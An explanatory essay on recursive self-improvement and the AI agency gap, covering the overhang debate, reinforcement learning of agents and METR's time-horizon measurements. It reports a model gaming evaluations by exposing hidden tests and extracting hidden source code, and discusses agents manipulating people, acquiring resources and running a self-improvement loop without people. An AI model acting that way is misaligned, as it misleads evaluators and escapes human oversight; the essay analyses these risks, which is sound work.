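# Recursive self-improvement after AI closes the agency gap

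## The argument and the six conditions it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which they do none. By that definition, the process has already begun, since AI systems now help to write the code for their successors. How far it can go is an open question. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, mentions economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months. "Intelligence explosion" usually means an acceleration of that size.

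AI systems have long had more knowledge than they could act on. According to one argument, once they can also pursue goals over long periods as well as skilled people can, they could take over AI research, and progress could then speed up sharply.

### Language models, agents and the work of AI research

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself it only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input so that it can write the next command.

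AI research involves several different jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of agents, lists the six categories as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

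A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide whether the idea deserves scarce computer time. The team then designs a test, writes the code, assembles the data, launches a training run and watches it for faults. They compare the new model with the old one and report to colleagues, who decide whether the change goes into the company's next main model. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. An AI system that excels at one step therefore does not speed up the others by itself.

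### Agency and the agency gap

Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, which involves planning, acting, noticing errors, recovering from them and choosing what to do next. Someone renovating a kitchen, for example, has to order the new cabinets before the old ones come out, notice in the second week that the floor slopes, work out which later jobs that affects, and get the plumber to come back. A person who has read every book on building could know which adhesive holds tile to plaster and still lack the agency to continue the job after finding the sloping floor. The agency gap is how far AI systems fall behind skilled humans in agency, as distinct from knowledge or skill at short tasks.

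*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides agency into seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results that contradict expectations, and doing all this without outside control. By these standards, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has a little agency and next to no knowledge, while the chatbots of a few years ago had knowledge but very little agency. Chai and Railton also connect agency with discovery. Anyone who acts on an expectation is running a small experiment, because the outcome can prove the expectation wrong. This is some reason to think agency matters more in research than in work that relies mostly on recall.

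The gap may close faster for some tasks than for others. In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of the tasks that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users.

### Good's argument and what agency adds

The idea of a runaway loop long predates language models. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there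 would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Much of his argument depends on this guess that human-level and far-beyond-human machines are close together in cost, and he offered no measurement to support it.

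The word "unquestionably" is also unjustified, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, or may take years to do it. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress can slow down even as the designers get cleverer. Good also sets a distant trigger for the explosion, a machine that beats everybody at everything.

In the agency version, the loop can start without AI surpassing humans at everything. Language models already have broad knowledge and do many short tasks better than people, so on this view they only need to match skilled humans at seeing a long project through. The 2023 essay *The Agency Overhang* lists recursive self-improvement among the things that would then become possible. This version is closer to a forecast than Good's conditional, because researchers can measure how long a project AI agents manage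 to complete and track its growth. It is also easier to refute, since progress might speed up while the gap is still wide, or continue much as before once the gap closes. Epoch AI allows for the first possibility, noting that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation because partial help already makes researchers faster.

Takeoff would follow, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes the speed of takeoff from when advanced AI arrives and from whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. A takeoff can be both fast and smooth. Writers use the speed labels loosely. The chapter calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes hours or days and slow if it takes months or years, whereas the "rapid" takeoff in the agency argument takes months to a few years.

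### The six conditions

To get from "AI systems have closed the agency gap" to "a rapid takeoff follows", the argument needs six things to be true.

1. Agency is the main thing missing. If AI systems also lack something else, such as the ability to learn a job over months of doing it, then closing this gap only uncovers another. *The Agency Overhang* makes the case for the condition and adds that agency could arrive suddenly. The main evidence on whether the gap is closing comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. They have a known blind spot. The benchmarks behind them, Epoch AI objects, leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

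2. Closing the gap covers all of AI research, judgement included. Research judgement, or taste, is skill in choosing problems, trusting or doubting results and abandoning dead ends. It might turn out to be practice under another name: Good observed that many chess ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. But in September 2026 people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Three experiments in which researchers gave agents whole research problems test this condition most directly.

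3. Returns to research effort exceed 1. This condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a system needs to reach a given capability. Efficiency doubles when the need halves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, put the past improvement at about threefold a year and cite a newer estimate of about sixfold. Returns to research effort, or r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the next doubling takes less than a doubling of all the effort spent so far, and the bigger workforce gets there sooner than it did last time. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the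 doublings drift apart. Models of a software-only loop, in which the chips stay fixed and only the algorithms, data and code improve, try to establish which side of 1 the true figure lies on.

4. Compute, data and the tasks left to humans do not cap progress. Say AI makes nine tenths of the work instantaneous and people do the last tenth at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes ten times faster and no more, however good the AI becomes. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and adds that compute may matter more as other constraints fall away. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how hard these limits bind. Estimates of how strong the loop is today test this condition and the previous one together, because the people and chips that slow research down are already part of what those estimates measure.

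5. One turn of the loop is short. A turn runs from one generation of AI researchers to a better one, with all the designing, training and testing in between. If a turn takes six months, two years have room for four turns, whatever each turn gains. Ord, who calls the length of a turn the generation time, examines what it does to the speed of a takeoff.

6. Gains spread beyond AI research to general capability. A loop could make AI systems very cheap to run without making them much cleverer. Ord remarks that models of the loop often track efficiency, so that what explodes in them is the supply of AI labour. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence. Nobody knows the exchange rate between the two. Genewein and colleagues describe the range: if each equal step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute (chips multiplied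 by efficiency), then even exponential growth in compute brings only steady, linear gains, but if capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. METR's investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bears on this condition because METR looked at capabilities. It also bears on the first, since it asks whether progress has sped up while people still run the research.

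Forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, must make assumptions about all six conditions.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"AI will speed up AI research" can describe four different futures. Suppose algorithmic efficiency was doubling every twelve months before AI contributed to the research. The table gives invented but typical figures for how long later doublings would take.

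| Outcome | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Steady faster growth | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1.2 months |
| Mathematical singularity | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 17 hours |

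In a one-off speed-up, AI helps researchers clear a backlog of improvements. The field ends up a year ahead of schedule, and then the old pace returns. In steady faster growth, the pace rises and stays at its new level, as it would if AI made every researcher more productive by a fixed factor. Even without feedback, a constant pace twelve times the old one would bring twelve years' worth of progress in a year, which already counts as an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense.

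Self-sustaining acceleration is different in kind, because each round of progress shortens the next one. It requires a fully automated loop with returns above 1 and no binding cap. A singularity is an extreme case in which the intervals shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite time. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twenty-four months, so mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In the row above the singularity, the intervals also shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

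The confusion is worse because people use "Singularity" for the result of any rapid takeoff, even one with no mathematical singularity in it, as Genewein and colleagues note. Someone measuring progress two years in would also struggle to tell which curve they were on, because the first four doublings in the table take 24 months under steady faster growth, 25 under self-sustaining acceleration and 22.5 on the way to a singularity. This limits what anyone can conclude from a single measured speed-up, like the one METR looked for at Anthropic.

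Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite. Something would slow the growth first, and the curve would flatten into an S. But the takeoff would still be rapid if AI capability followed the explosive path only briefly and levelled off many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows where the flattening would begin for automated AI research.

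## The agency overhang: the 2023 argument that agency would arrive suddenly

If agency is the main thing AI systems lack, a lot depends on how quickly they acquire it. People would have time to study weak agents before strong ones exist if the gap closed over a decade, but not if it closed in a month.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could explain a point of law or write a short program in seconds, but it lost track of tasks that took a few dozen steps. *The Agency Overhang* appeared soon afterwards and treated this mismatch as a danger in itself. AI safety writers use "overhang" for a resource that sits idle until a missing piece arrives and then comes into use all at once. The older example is computer chips, which can accumulate for years before anyone writes the program that makes the most of them. That program can then run on all of them immediately. In the essay, the idle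 resource is cognitive ability and the missing piece is skill at making and carrying out plans.

### From short tasks to a fast jump

The essay notes that GPT-4 already beat people at many things they do quickly, but was poor at anything that required a long plan. It argues that somebody will eventually close this gap, whether by training on more of the same text, inventing new training methods or writing better software around the model. The danger is the same whichever route works, because the first AI system to plan well would also have the models' other abilities, such as fast programming and fluent writing. The essay predicts that such a system would be much better at acquiring money and computers, manipulating large groups of people and improving itself.

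Some of these routes seemed to need little computing. Training GPT-4 took a huge amount, but anyone with access to the finished model could write software around it, which developers call scaffolding. The best-known scaffold was AutoGPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards. According to *On AutoGPT*, a commentary from the same spring, the program had GPT-4 turn a goal into a list of tasks, rank them and carry them out with a web browser and other tools. It kept the results in a memory outside the model, had GPT-4 assess the situation, and added new tasks to the list. If such a simple program could turn a chatbot into an agent, some more tinkering might produce a much better one. According to the essay, the change might take weeks or months, or come very suddenly in the middle of a training run.

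A jump is plausible because small gains in per-step reliability compound over a long project. Suppose a project has a hundred steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one project in 38,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. An observer who looked only at finished projects would see almost none for a long time and then a steep rise. But going from 90% to 99.9% means eliminating 99 of every 100 errors, which may be slow.

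The essay also describes a form of recursive self-improvement that needs few chips. A model writes better scaffolding for itself, which makes it a better programmer, and then uses that skill to improve the scaffolding again. People were already trying this with AutoGPT when the essay came out. According to the essay, these attempts were unlikely to achieve much yet because scaffolded models were still far worse programmers than people.

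A related argument concerns a "planning overhang". Language models are getting good at forecasting and planning while pursuing no goals. Researchers once expected a different order, in which the first AI agents would have goals of their own but be bad at reaching them, and would then become cleverer. A later agent that does have goals could consult the language models and act on excellent plans, even if it planned poorly itself. This is awkward for safety research, because bringing the planning models up to human level would greatly help an agent that could not plan, while adding little to what people can already do.

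People who accepted the overhang drew opposite conclusions from it. *The Agency Overhang* called for developers to stop training more powerful models and to study agency in weak ones such as GPT-3. *On AutoGPT* recommended building agents immediately, while the models were too weak to do much harm, so that problems would arrive gradually. This second recommendation shows that the argument for a sudden jump assumes agency will keep lagging behind other capabilities. If people work on agency as hard as on everything else, they use up the overhang as they go. For agency to jump suddenly, the missing piece must need few resources but still be hard to find, and it must work almost at once when someone finds it.

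### Nesov's claim that settled methods could carry the loop

*The Agency Overhang* is about an agent that is superhuman in many ways. Vladimir Nesov made a stronger claim about a more limited agent, in a comment on *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (Herd, 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can do.) Nesov used "agency" to mean skilled use of tools, with high reliability where actions are costly. Such a system might keep the loop of self-improvement going even if it never had an important new idea. It would apply settled methods, as an engineer does, and the loop would eventually produce the abilities the system had lacked, without human input.

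A lot of AI development would suit such an engineer. To make the next model, a team can collect more data, write more practice tasks, try a range of settings on small models and repeat the best one at full scale. This takes patience and care more than originality. The emphasis on actions that take a lot of time or computing power makes sense here, since a bad training run can waste weeks of computer time, while a bad web search wastes seconds. If each round makes the model slightly better at everything, including inventiveness, the model should at some point become inventive enough for original research. Repeated rounds would then produce research judgement, so nobody would need to supply it at the start.

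But the settled methods might run out of gains before that happens, or improve only what developers already know how to measure. Nesov also conceded that without those abilities the AI might lose its speed advantage, leaving human-led research faster and dependent mostly on the supply and cost of compute. The claim is therefore about whether a loop could keep running without people, not how fast it would run. A loop with returns below 1 could also run indefinitely while slowing down.

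Seth Herd, who had asked the original question, considered this a separate but interesting issue. Herd thought general problem-solving is so useful that progress towards it is inevitable. That may be right, but human researchers could make that progress, so its inevitability isn't evidence for Nesov's mechanism.

### Christiano's case that weaker versions come first

Five years before the overhang essay, Paul Christiano gave a general reason to doubt sudden jumps. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If that version has nearly as much effect, the world will have changed a good deal before the full version arrives. By the same reasoning, an AI system that improves itself slowly should come before one that does so quickly.

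In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposed measuring this by how quickly the world economy doubles. He expected it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but growth could still rise from 3% to 19% and then to 100% within a few years, which would count as rapid in the agency argument.

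Christiano considered the comparison of humans with chimpanzees the best argument against his view. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and chimpanzees have almost no technology, so a modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so usefulness should grow more smoothly.

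Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a long written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in a fast takeoff, accepted that every invention has forerunners but denied that the forerunners have proportionate effects. He argued that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their successful aeroplane, and that a design with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights may accomplish nothing. He added that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change that opened up many skills at once, so such changes exist. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

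Whether agency arrives suddenly depends largely on whether a partly capable agent is useful. The hundred-step arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's argument when a single mistake ruins the task and nobody is checking the work. But if a person checks and corrects the work every ten steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of the ten-step stretches without help, and it may already be worth paying for. AI companies have mostly used agents under this kind of supervision, so partly capable agents brought in money and attention well before agents could work alone, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

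### Doubts that the agency was there to release

Other objections concern the stock of idle ability itself. *On the future of language models* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023) pointed out that a language model learns by imitating what people write. Its answers can improve quickly until they are about as good as the best human ones, but progress should then slow because the training text contains nothing better to imitate. Cotton-Barratt thought it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability, and so gave more weight to a takeoff lasting several years. On this view, the ability that agency would unlock is more like that of a vast staff of experts with somewhat impaired judgment than a great reserve of superhuman ability.

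*The Limit of Language Models* rejects any such ceiling, arguing that in the limit a text predictor can learn about the universe and not only about the people who wrote the text. For example, to reliably predict the next number in a chemistry paper's table of results, a model would have to know how the reaction comes out, which the chemist learned only by running it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) also argues that human performance on a task is not an upper bound. These arguments remove the ceiling in principle, but they don't show that a model of any practical size would get past it by imitation alone. Cotton-Barratt had suggested a more practical method, which is to train a model on a measure of success so that its performance no longer depends on how well people do the task. Cotton-Barratt expected this to work early for software, where success is easy to check,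 and later for research and for getting things done in the world, where feedback is slow.

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis went further and denied that language models have any agency to draw out. For Ruthenis, agency means staying on target even when a task becomes much more complicated than the patterns a model has memorised. Programming agents broke down once their codebase became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. Ruthenis held that newer models had only memorised more patterns, and argued that if language models had even a little real agency, the crudest AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out.

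The history of reasoning in language models gives good reason to doubt that last step. Early models did somewhat better when users told them to think step by step, but no such instruction could get them to reason at great length, trying an approach, recognising a dead end and avoiding similar ones. Models did that only after developers trained them on problems with checkable answers. Once some models had the skill, about a thousand worked examples were enough to bring it out in another. So a model can need very little training to show an ability that prompting does not bring out, and AutoGPT was essentially an elaborate set of prompts. The counterargument in the bear case is that step-by-step prompting had at least helped a little from the beginning, while in early 2025 nobody knew of a comparable trick that made a model a better agent.

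Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was also doubtful, but for a different reason. Anyone who builds a company or a large program gradually learns things specific to that project, such as who is responsible for what, which parts depend on which, and what has already failed. None of this is on the internet, so a model has to hold all of it in its context, the text it can take in at one time. Models are better than people at absorbing such material within minutes, but people are far better at it over months.

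Byrnes sorts tasks by imagining that a bright newcomer replaces the worker halfway through. If the newcomer can read the notes and carry on, models should eventually be able to do the task, however long it is. Translating ten thousand help pages would pass this test. Finding out why a twenty-year-old billing system charges some customers twice probably would not, because someone who has spent a month working on it knows things they never wrote down. AI research may still include enough tasks that pass for agents to speed it up considerably. But workers often can't tell in advance which details a successor will need, so fewer tasks may pass than one would expect. If Byrnes is right, models lack something important besides agency, and the first of the six conditions fails.

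### How developers trained agency into models

Early scaffolds gave the argument little support. In the spring of 2023, *On AutoGPT* found almost nothing that AutoGPT had accomplished. The program got distracted, went in circles and left jobs half finished. Some users found it good for market research, but most of the praise was for things GPT-4 could essentially do anyway. *On AutoGPT* still predicted rapid improvement, and predicted that tinkering would show which problems better scaffolding could fix and which lay in the model. Two years later, *A Bear Case* described increasingly contrived scaffolds that brought almost no improvement. Neither piece is a controlled comparison, but one is by an optimist about scaffolding and the other by a sceptic, and they describe much the same failure. Believers in the overhang could still answer that few people had put serious work into memory or self-control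 for agents, so the overhang remained.

One commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model*, a 2023 post about how openly to discuss what AI agents can do, predicted that developers would use the method that later worked, reinforcement learning in complicated environments. The commenter doubted that agents would come mainly from splitting tasks into pieces that people can follow. *The Agency Overhang* had also speculated that further training would help models work inside a scaffold, though it reported no known attempts.

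Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. For an agent, the developer needs a task, a computer on which the model can act, and an automatic check of the result. The task might be to repair a faulty program, and the check might be a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. In one common version of the method, training goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, say sixteen. Each attempt is a long series of thoughts, commands and responses from the computer.
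2. The checker gives each attempt a score. Suppose two attempts pass and get 1, and fourteen fail and get 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average score, here 0.125, from each attempt's score. The two successes end up with a weight of +0.875 and each failure with −0.125.
4. It adjusts the model so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the weights.
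5. The model goes on to other tasks, and the cycle repeats a great many times.

The model can learn to notice an error or when to give up on an approach without being shown how. Attempts in which it happens to do so pass more often, and training reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that pass. This is how the method can teach agency, whereas internet text mostly shows finished work and leaves out the hours of false starts.

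The arithmetic also suggests why agency did not arrive suddenly. If all sixteen attempts fail, the average is 0, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all sixteen pass. The model can learn from a task only if it already succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so developers can't take a model that copes with ten-minute jobs and train it directly on jobs that last a month. They have to lengthen the tasks in stages, because the model must improve at one length before it can learn from somewhat longer tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to run and are harder to check. Partial credit and worked examples reduce this limit but don't remove it.

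Ruthenis had expected this kind of training to produce reliable tools for fixed environments, and only in domains where checking is easy. Agents have since moved well past the breakdowns that *A Bear Case* described. But in OpenAI's November 2026 report, they did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the software that serves models to users. Tests can check much of that software, so ease of checking can't fully explain where agents do well. This unevenness is closer to the bear case, in which a model can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one.

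It is also hard to tell how much of the progress is in agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) objects that benchmarks for agents measure agency and intelligence together. A model may finish more tasks because it plans better, or because it has more knowledge and makes fewer mistakes that it has to recover from. METR's time horizons have lengthened steadily over these years, but they don't separate the two either. They also differ by orders of magnitude between domains, as *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out, so there is no single date on which the gap closed or will close.

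### What is left of the sudden version

The argument that agency would arrive suddenly was wrong as a forecast for 2023 to 2026. More than three years after AutoGPT, agents are far better and the gap is much narrower, but it has not closed, and it never collapsed within a single month. An overhang also depends on people neglecting agency, and that neglect did not last. AutoGPT rose to the top of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, almost as soon as it appeared, and companies that saw a market for agents went on to train models to act as agents. Scaffolding, the easier route, did little by itself, and the training that worked took years of effort.

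Christiano's picture fits these years much better, since weak agents came first and people found uses for them. His economic prediction is still open. His argument is mainly about the time before AI systems can do research by themselves, so a gradual approach to full agency doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff afterwards.

The strong form of the bear case has held up no better than the sudden version. Ruthenis expected other views to lose nearly all their probability by the end of 2025, but the agents of 2026 have made those views more plausible. A weaker form could still be true. Training may lengthen the tasks a model can handle one increment at a time, at a steeply rising cost, without ever giving the model a general skill that works at any length. The steady progress so far fits both this view and the slow development of a general skill.

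The essay was right that existing models were a sufficient base for agency. Developers added agency to language models without first inventing another kind of AI, so each improvement in agency built on everything the models already knew. The effects could also be abrupt even where the ability grows smoothly. A company won't let an agent manage an expensive training run unsupervised until the agent is very reliable, but may then hand over many such jobs within a short time.

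The overhang argument may now apply to a different missing ability. If today's agents lack research judgement, or the ability to learn a job over months, then agency is now one of the capabilities that can't be fully used without it. An easy way to supply the missing ability would then unlock far more than AutoGPT could have in 2023. Agency took years to develop, which is a reason to expect the missing ability to take years too, though it is only one precedent.

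## Long tasks on benchmarks and in real work: METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal figures

The best evidence on how far the agency gap has closed comes from METR, which gives agents test tasks that it has also paid skilled people to do, and OpenAI, which tracks how often agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. Both sets of results show agents managing longer tasks every few months, but the length of those tasks differs widely between the two. On METR's newest tests, the best public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. At OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

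### How METR turns a stopwatch into a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from people who were testing the task itself.

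METR uses "long task" to mean one that people can't easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task takes agency as well as knowledge. It is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

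Each agent attempts every task six times. METR plots the agent's success rate against task length and fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. They don't depend on how long the agent takes, which is typically several times less than a person takes on the tasks it completes.

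GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points fix the whole curve, which has the form

odds of success = (H / t)^k

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off. Odds are successes per failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. With H at 137 minutes and t at 25, H / t is about 5.5. Raising 5.5 to the power 0.81 gives 4, so k is 0.81, and the other success rates follow.

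| Task length | 25 min | 1 hour | 2 h 17 min | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 66% | 50% | 39% | 26% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 still had about a one-in-four chance of completing a full day's work, but on the same curve it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

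A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it never solves. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, three attempts would solve 88% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, they would solve only about 63%.

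### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, using 170 tasks and 13 models. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the horizon of frontier models had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 passed two hours that August. By the end of the year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein about the method, opens with that figure.

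METR was now running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original trend had taken contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) had released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The new suite had 31 long tasks, but people had completed timed attempts at only five. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

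*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold if they double every 196 days. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling roughly every four months, though the two figures come from different tasks.

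The faster pace may partly reflect which skills developers have trained. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Another test, whose set-up had not been a focus of that training, showed no speed-up, but it had too little data to rule one out. METR's main suite also consists of tasks a computer can mark, so its trend may be faster than progress in work that is harder to check.

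### Uncertain horizons, steadier growth

The horizon estimates for individual models are very imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When an agent solves most of a suite, the few tasks it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%, so one more success or failure can move the horizon by hours.

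Time horizon estimates also depend on scoring rules. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model exploited the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. It sometimes used trial submissions to expose hidden tests, and once it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. A system that finds such shortcuts clearly has some agency, but it has not done the task. When METR counted these attempts as failures, its estimate was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate past the range that METR considers reliable.

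The human timings are another source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the average as exact in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. People who gave up or got the task wrong would presumably have needed longer to succeed, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the timings were off in the same direction by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

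The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler identified one possible error that could change the slope but could not be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones.

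Another problem is the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI barely rose with human time, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes growth look more impressive than it was while models were crossing this range. It doesn't explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past the range by then.

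### Tests that are cleaner than work

Even a precise time horizon could be a poor guide to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence on whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. The criticism of the tasks draws on a list that METR itself published: automatic marking leaves little room for open-ended problems and value judgements, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes.

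Real research has all of these features. A researcher with one chance to use a large block of chips has to persuade colleagues, guard against an expensive error and decide whether an ambiguous result justifies continuing. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks even within its own suite, and that their performance falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole and not just whether it passes automatic tests.

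METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined why AI tools had slowed software developers down in a randomised trial, even though many of the tasks were about an hour long and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. METR suggested that this was partly because agents do much better on work that a computer can score. Code that passes every test can still need an hour of tidying before anyone would want to use it.

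Witkin's objections are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of a researcher's job, but they don't show that the trend is meaningless. At OpenAI, success on real tasks has risen along with progress on the benchmark, which we would have no reason to expect if the two were unrelated.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's figures come from ordinary work rather than invented tasks, but nobody timed a person doing that work. OpenAI instead grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. According to its September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked for. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success rates.

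Excluding the uncertain cases may leave out a lot of the work that needs judgement. An agent that repairs a crashed program leaves a clear outcome for the classifier to find, but an agent that suggests which of two experiments to run may not. The September figures also counted tasks as successful when a human had helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

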